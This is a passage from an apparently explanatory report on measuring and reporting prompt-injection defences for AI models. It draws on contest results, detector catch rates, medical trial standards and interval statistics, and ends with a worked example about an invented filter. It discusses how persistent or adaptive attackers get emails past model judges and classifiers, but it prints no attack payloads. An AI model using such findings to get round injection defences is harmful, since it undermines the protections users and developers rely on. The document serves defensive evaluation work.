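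The model judge performed much better when measured by attempt than by attacker. When the researchers later ran it on the 25,323 first-phase emails that had triggered the tool, it caught 99.4% of them. Yet nearly a third of the teams that attacked it in the leaking task got an email past it. A developer who saw only the 99.4% would badly underestimate a persistent attacker, because participants had aimed most of those emails at other defences, and people who targeted the judge had hundreds of tries to find one it missed.

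Fixed test sets can also understate how vulnerable a model is. Meta SecAlign, the injection-resistant model from the METAPI tests, had an ASR below 5% on older benchmarks. The contest's emails succeeded against it 32% of the time, although the contestants had never had access to it.

In the second phase, nobody beat the combined defences on GPT-4o-mini. The organisers had changed six parts of the defences at once and dropped two of the four retrieval set-ups, so the result doesn't show how much any single improvement helped. The attacks had also changed. An updated text classifier caught 67.8% of the first-phase attacks but only 48.7% of the second-phase ones, while the latest version of TaskTracker rose from 88.1% to 99.8%. The model judge fell from 99.4% to 96.5%, which put it behind TaskTracker.

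### False alarms and real traffic

A detector's detection rate and false-alarm rate are measured on different data, because only harmless messages can cause false alarms. LLMail-Inject's organisers measured detection on attacks, but set their classifiers' thresholds using harmless material, including 300 synthetic emails, to keep false alarms below 5%. They also report false alarms on Enron's archive of real company email. Weighing false alarms against detected attacks also requires knowing the share of real messages that are attacks, which neither kind of data provides. If 1 email in 10,000 is an attack, a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate will raise about 100 false alarms for every attack that arrives.

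The prompt-injection tables for Opus 5 and Astra don't include corresponding rates for how often legitimate actions were blocked. They also don't measure how often real attackers use each kind of attack, so none of their averages estimates the risk to a customer. TechRepublic notes that OpenAI's 3.77% is a share of attempts in test environments, not the probability of a breach. Anthropic's tests are probably harsher than ordinary use in one respect, because they give the attacker many tries at scenarios it has practised on.

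Developers rarely explain why they keep a test set private. Anthropic states that its 129 browser environments never appear in training. Publishing them would make that harder to guarantee, which may be why it keeps them private. The contest's organisers are more explicit about what they held back. They released the emails, the code and four of the defences, but couldn't release a text classifier that Microsoft uses in production, and published its verdict on every submission instead. Outsiders can't run that classifier on new attacks, but they can recalculate every rate that depends on it and count the attacks it caught that another defence missed.

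## How to report a reduction in attack success

Medicine has had written rules for reporting a reduction in risk since 1996, when the first CONSORT checklist appeared for randomised trials, in which chance decides which patients get which treatment. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the current 30-item version. For any outcome that either happens or doesn't, such as death, authors should give the number of patients analysed and the result for each group, and the size of the effect in both absolute and relative terms, with its margin of error.

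The companion guide, *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, prints a model table from a trial in newborn babies. Of the babies treated early, 429 of 1,344 (31.9%) had died or still needed oxygen at their due date, compared with 514 of 1,346 (38.2%) of those treated later. The risk ratio was 0.84, an RRR of 16%, and the absolute reduction was 6.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 9.9). Readers can check these results from the four counts. The guide asks for both measures because doctors and lay people tend to overestimate an effect when they see only the relative reduction, and because the absolute reduction depends on the baseline risk and so is less likely to hold for other patients.

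Most researchers don't follow this rule. *Current practice in analysing and reporting binary outcome data* found that 8% of trial reports gave both measures with intervals, and *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios* gives a range of 8% to 20% across several reviews. The first paper also suggests that the rule may be stricter than necessary, since a reader who has the rate in each group needs only one measure of effect. That's a fair objection, and it means the underlying counts are the most important thing to publish.

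### The number needed to treat

Laupacis, Sackett and Roberts (1988), in *An Assessment of Clinically Useful Measures of the Consequences of Treatment*, proposed another way to express a benefit. The number needed to treat (NNT) is the number of patients a doctor must treat to prevent one bad outcome, calculated as 1 divided by the absolute reduction. Cook and Sackett (1995), in *The number needed to treat*, apply it to the blood-pressure drugs that cut strokes by 40% in each of two groups of patients. Doctors would have to treat about 13 patients at moderate risk for five years to prevent one stroke, compared with 167 at mild risk.

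The same calculation works for attacks. The defence that cut successes from 40 in 200 to 10 in 200 had an absolute reduction of 15 points, so it prevented one success for every 6.7 attacks. But most messages aren't attacks. If 1 message in 10,000 is an attack, the defence has to screen about 67,000 messages to prevent one success. If it also spoils 1 harmless message in 1,000, it will spoil about 67 of them for each success it prevents, which the RRR of 75% doesn't show.

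The NNT has the weaknesses of the absolute reduction and is also sensitive to rounding. In an example from Kristiansen, about 51% of untreated patients and 44% of treated ones died, which suggests an NNT of 14, but the unrounded difference was 6.4 points and the NNT was 16. The NNT's interval can also be hard to read. Cook and Sackett calculate it by inverting the two ends of the interval for the absolute reduction. If that interval runs from −1 to 4 points, the inverted ends are −100 and 25, and the plausible values lie outside them. The defence might prevent one success in every 25 or more attacks, or cause one in every 100 or more. The absolute reduction is better for a results table, and the NNT is more useful for explaining the result to a customer.

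### How the format affects readers

Akl and colleagues (2011) reviewed 35 studies, with 83 comparisons, of how health professionals and consumers respond to the same risks presented in different formats. Cochrane's *Using different statistical formats for presenting health information* summarises the results. The table gives the differences between formats, measured in standard deviations. A positive number means the first format scored higher.

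| Comparison | Understanding | Perceived size of benefit | Persuasiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRR against absolute reduction | 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| RRR against NNT | 0.73 | 1.15 | 0.65 |
| Absolute reduction against NNT | 0.42 | 0.79 | 0.05 |

People understood the relative risk reduction about as well as the absolute reduction, but found the relative figure more persuasive. Professionals did no better than consumers. Akl and colleagues rated the evidence as moderate quality, and none of the comparisons measured what people went on to do.

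*Presenting the improved possibility for staying well*, a test of family doctors, found a much larger effect. Asked whether they would take a drug that halved their risk of dying from heart disease over ten years, 90 of 132 doctors (68%) said yes. Asked about a drug that raised their chance of avoiding such a death from 98% to 99%, which is the same benefit, 25 of 136 (18%) said yes. But the first question left out the baseline, so the two groups didn't have the same information. OpenAI used the second format for Astra when it reported the share of attacks that failed. That share rose by less than four percentage points, but the same change is a relative risk reduction of 94%.

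In *The Effect of Alternative Summary Statistics for Communicating Risk Reduction*, Carling, Kristoffersen and colleagues (2009) tested ways of presenting risk reduction in a randomised trial about statins. They suggest that natural frequencies, such as "10 in 200", are probably the best choice. Natural frequencies also always include a denominator, which is an advantage when reporting attacks.

### The argument over Covid-19 vaccines

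In the main trial of the Pfizer vaccine, 8 of 18,198 vaccinated people developed Covid-19, compared with 162 of 18,325 in the placebo group. *Considerations in Understanding Vaccine Effectiveness* calculates a relative risk reduction (RRR) of about 95% and an absolute reduction of 0.84 percentage points, or one case prevented for every 119 people vaccinated. News reports gave the 95% figure. *Outcome Reporting Bias in COVID-19 mRNA Vaccine Clinical Trials* (Brown, 2021) argued that leaving out the absolute figure could bias how people judged the vaccines.

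Other people used the absolute figures to claim that the vaccines barely worked. Full Fact's *Covid-19 vaccines are very effective* replied that these figures show how much the vaccines reduced an already low risk during the trials, and don't contradict the evidence that the vaccines work. Claimants in a court case against AstraZeneca said its vaccine had cut risk by "only 1.2 per cent" instead of about 70%. The Conversation compared their claim to a newspaper campaign about bacon, which raises a person's risk of bowel cancer by 20% in relative terms and 1 percentage point in absolute terms.

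Full Fact is right about what the vaccines do. The absolute reduction would have grown if the trials had run for longer or through a worse wave of infection. The absolute reduction can also rank vaccines in the wrong order. Pfizer's vaccine had a slightly higher relative risk reduction than Moderna's (95.1% against 94.1%). Yet *Correction to Lancet Microbe 2021* (2021), which amends a comment by Olliaro, Torreele and Vaillant, gives the number needed to vaccinate as 119 for Pfizer and 81 for Moderna. Pfizer's looks worse because a smaller share of the unvaccinated people in its trial caught the disease. Brown is right that a health service also needs the absolute figure, but it should calculate that figure from the current risk in its own population.

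The baseline success rate in an attack test depends on which attacks the testers choose, so an absolute reduction of 4 points on a test set doesn't predict how much safer a customer will be. The absolute reduction is still worth reporting because it shows how often attacks worked before the defence was added and lets the reader check the relative risk reduction (RRR).

The calculations in the vaccine dispute also use different denominators. Brown gives the absolute reduction for Pfizer's vaccine as 0.7 percentage points instead of 0.84. The vaccinated group had 154 fewer cases, so a reduction of 0.7 points implies about 22,000 people in each group, and 0.84 implies about 18,300. Brown probably counted more of the people who enrolled, while the other calculation counted only those eligible for the main analysis. The RRR is about 95% either way, because both groups are larger by the same proportion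 in Brown's count.

### Intention-to-treat and per-protocol analysis

Trial statisticians call the two options in this choice intention-to-treat and per-protocol analysis. An intention-to-treat analysis keeps every patient in their randomly assigned group, including patients who never took the drug. A per-protocol analysis keeps only those who finished the trial without major departures from the plan. The CONSORT guide recommends intention-to-treat, because dropping patients after the trial has begun can undo the balance between the groups.

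Net ASR, which counts every planned attack, resembles an intention-to-treat result, and effective ASR resembles a per-protocol one. The analogy is imperfect because a patient who skips doses misses the treatment, while an agent that never opens the malicious page misses the attack. Skipped doses tend to make an intention-to-treat analysis understate what the drug can do. The agent is more like a vaccinated person who is never exposed to the virus. Vaccine trials can safely count such people because randomisation makes exposure similar in both groups. A defence can change exposure by sending the agent somewhere else, so net ASR may overstate how well the model resists attacks.

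Attackers can also study a defence and change their methods within hours, which has no parallel in an ordinary drug trial. Neither kind of analysis accounts for this, because both cover a fixed set of attacks.

Attack tests also differ from clinical trials because attackers can retry. A trial usually counts whether each patient had the outcome at least once during a fixed period. The nearest equivalent to that period for attacks is the number of attempts allowed. A reported reduction is incomplete without this number, as a survival rate is without the number of years.

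The CONSORT guide tells authors to define who was in each analysis and to avoid labels such as "per protocol" and "modified intention-to-treat", which researchers use in different ways. A tester can likewise write "of all 600 planned attacks" or "of the 534 attacks that reached the model", which is clearer than a label such as "ASR-valid".

### A reporting standard

The nine items below apply to any comparison of a system with and without a defence, provided the testers have also defined success, checked their judge, and allowed the same number of attempts in both conditions.

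1. Name the scope beside every rate. Readers need to know which attacks, which target and how many attempts a percentage covers, and they need it next to the number, since people copy numbers without the surrounding text. Anthropic's "less than 0.08%" lost its unit on the way from a system card to a help page.

2. Give the counts. "19 of 315" contains the rate, and it also shows how much evidence is behind it. Without counts, readers have to work backwards from rounded percentages, which is often impossible.

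3. Take both rates from the same cases, with the same judge, model and settings. Otherwise a change in any of these can look like an effect of the defence. If the baseline has to come from an older test, the result is a comparison of two tests and should say so.

4. Report the absolute and the relative reduction, each with an interval. The RRR is less affected by attacks that never work, and the absolute reduction shows when a large percentage comes from a handful of successes. The interval should be for the reduction itself. The CONSORT guide lists separate intervals for each group as a common error, because readers can't easily combine them.

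5. For paired data, publish all four counts from the paired table (a, b, c and d), so that other people can run a paired test and see whether the defence made some attacks work. Testers who ran each case several times should publish the number of successes per case.

6. State the rule for selecting cases and when it was fixed. A subset chosen after looking at the results will tend to flatter the defence. The problem is common in medicine. In one survey that the CONSORT guide cites, surgical trials reported 54 subgroup analyses, and the researchers had chosen 91% of them after the fact. The number of runs should be fixed in advance too. A tester who checks for a significant result at five evenly spaced points during an experiment, using the usual 5% threshold each time, has about a 14% chance of finding an effect where there is none.

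7. List exclusions separately for each condition, with reasons. Ten crashes without the defence and eighty with it would be a warning that the defence breaks the agent. The CONSORT guide doesn't accept "protocol deviation" as a sufficient reason for leaving out a patient, and "invalid run" isn't one either. It helps to show how far the RRR would move if the missing runs had all gone one way or the other.

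8. Give the aggregate and the subset results together. Each corrects a false impression that the other could leave. Testers who claim that a defence works better on one group should test the difference between the groups' reductions. A significant result in one group and a non-significant one in another isn't enough, because the second group may simply be smaller.

9. Report the effect on harmless requests, using the same configuration. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish an inferential claim, which generalises from the cases tested, from an evaluative claim, such as that one treatment is "superior", which may also depend on side effects and cost. A defence that refuses everything has an excellent RRR. The CONSORT guide asks for harms even when the count is zero, since silence could mean that there were none or that nobody looked.

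Counts and selection rules reveal very little about how an attack works, and a developer can publish them while keeping the attacks private, so the objection that more detail would help attackers is weak. A better objection is that fuller reporting takes more resources, because item 9 needs a second set of tests and item 3 may need new baseline runs. A team without those resources can still report what it didn't measure.

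A checklist may not change much by itself. Hopewell and colleagues cite a review of evaluations covering 16,604 trials, in which reports in journals that endorsed CONSORT were more complete on 25 of 27 items. They add that this doesn't prove the endorsement was the cause. Better journals may both endorse checklists and publish better reports. Few trials give both absolute and relative effects, which suggests that somebody has to enforce the items.

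### Intervals for small counts

Few attacks succeed against a good defence, so the usual formula for a margin of error often fails. The strongest defence in the pikit experiment let through about 1 attack in 315, or 0.32%. The usual formula, the rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, gives an interval from −0.3% to 0.9%, but a success rate can't be negative, and the upper end is too low. The Wilson interval, which doesn't treat the observed rate as the true rate when calculating the standard error, runs from 0.06% to 1.8%. An exact calculation from the binomial distribution gives 0.01% to 1.8%.

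Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) advise against using the central limit theorem, which justifies the standard formula, in evaluations with fewer than a few hundred data points. Most high-risk subsets in attack tests are smaller than that.

When no attack succeeds, the standard formula gives a margin of error of zero. The rule of three gives a sensible upper limit instead. If the true success rate is p, the chance of no successes in n independent attacks is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that still leaves a 5% chance of this satisfies

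(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For large n, the solution is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Zero successes in 315 attacks are therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%. To rule out a rate above 0.1%, testers would need about 3,000 attacks without a success.

The approximation is less accurate for very small sets, but the exact equation is easy to solve. Zero successes in 14 runs, the smallest number consistent with Anthropic's browser challenge set, would be compatible with a true rate as high as 19%.

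A fall to zero also makes the RRR 100%, and that figure needs a limit too. Suppose testers make the same number of runs with and without the defence, and the defended success rate is really q times the baseline. If successes are rare, each one has a chance of about 1 / (1 + q) of occurring in an undefended run. The chance that all k successes do so is that fraction to the power k. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

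q = 20^(1/k) − 1

With 19 baseline successes and none with the defence, q could be as high as 0.17, so the true reduction might be only 83%. The reduction would be at least 92% with 40 baseline successes, but might be as low as 18% with 5. With 4 or fewer, the result doesn't rule out the possibility that the defence has no effect. The calculation ignores pairing and is cautious when attacks succeed often.

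### Cases that share a payload or a baseline

All these formulas treat the cases as independent, but many test sets reuse the same material. The 315 pikit cases are 35 payloads, each in nine combinations of attack and delivery route. If a payload asks for something the model would never do, all nine of its cases will probably fail.

Statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect. For m cases per payload, and a correlation r between the results of cases that share one,

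Design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

With m = 9 and r = 0.3 (an invented value), the design effect is 3.4. The 315 cases then give about as much information as 93 independent ones, and the standard error is 1.8 times the value from the simple formula. If no attacks succeeded, the rule of three applied to 93 cases would give an upper limit of about 3% on the success rate. If cases with the same payload always had the same result, there would be only 35 independent observations, and the limit would be 8%. Testers can't estimate the correlation from results with no successes, so they have to estimate it from the undefended runs.

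Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends standard errors that allow for such clusters, and reports that on popular benchmarks they can be more than three times as large as the simple ones. Resampling is an easy way to get an interval for an RRR. The tester draws 35 payloads at random from the original 35, allowing repeats, and takes all the runs that belong to each one. After calculating the RRR for this new set, the tester repeats the process several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. (This works poorly when only a few payloads ever succeed.)

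The same method works when several defences share a baseline. If nine defences are compared with one set of undefended runs, each payload drawn in the resampling has to include its undefended runs and its runs under all nine defences. Every resampled comparison then includes the chance variation that the nine results share.

Whether to allow for clusters depends on whether the claim is only about these 35 payloads or also about others. NIST makes the same distinction between a fixed benchmark and all similar questions. Either claim has to account for variation between repeated runs, but a claim about other payloads also has to account for the choice of these 35.

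### A misleading sentence, rewritten

Suppose a company sells Tollgate, an invented filter for an email assistant, and its launch post contains this sentence:

"In tests against high-risk attacks, Tollgate reduced attack success by 91%."

The company ran 600 attacks, each with its own payload, once without Tollgate and once with it. Before the test, it had used separate screening runs to select two high-risk delivery routes, and 120 of the attacks used these routes. It also gave the assistant 400 ordinary tasks in each condition.

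| | High-risk routes | Other routes | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks planned | 120 | 480 | 600 |
| Successes without Tollgate | 48 (40.0%) | 12 (2.5%) | 60 (10.0%) |
| Successes with Tollgate | 12 (10.0%) | 9 (1.9%) | 21 (3.5%) |
| Worked in both conditions (a) | 9 | 5 | 14 |
| Worked only without Tollgate (b) | 39 | 7 | 46 |
| Worked only with Tollgate (c) | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Worked in neither (d) | 69 | 464 | 533 |
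| Absolute reduction, in points (95% interval) | 30.0 (20.9 to 39.1) | 0.6 (−0.7 to 2.0) | 6.5 (4.2 to 8.8) |
| RRR (95% interval) | 75% (58% to 85%) | 25% (−40% to 60%) | 65% (48% to 77%) |
| Never reached the model, without / with | 4 / 9 | 26 / 57 | 30 / 66 |
| No verdict, without / with | 1 / 3 | 3 / 8 | 4 / 11 |
| Ordinary tasks completed, without / with | | | 352 / 336 of 400 |

The 91% figure comes from comparing the 40.0% baseline for high-risk routes with the 3.5% defended rate for all attacks. The correct reduction for high-risk routes is 75%. The logarithms of the two risk ratios differ by 2.6 standard errors (p = 0.009), which suggests that Tollgate works better on high-risk routes than on the others.

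The rates count runs without a verdict, and attacks that never reached the model, as failed attacks. If the attack had succeeded in all 11 defended runs without a verdict and in none of the 4 undefended ones, the overall RRR would be 47%. Performance on ordinary tasks drops by 4 points, and the company should publish the paired counts for those tasks as well.

A fair summary of the results needs only two sentences:

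"In a test of 600 attacks with one attempt each, Tollgate cut successes from 60 to 21 (10.0% to 3.5%), a 65% reduction with a 95% interval from 48% to 77%. On the 120 attacks by routes we had classed as high-risk beforehand, it cut successes from 48 to 12, a 75% reduction. The assistant completed 336 of 400 ordinary tasks with Tollgate and 352 without it. We did not test attackers who adapt to the filter."
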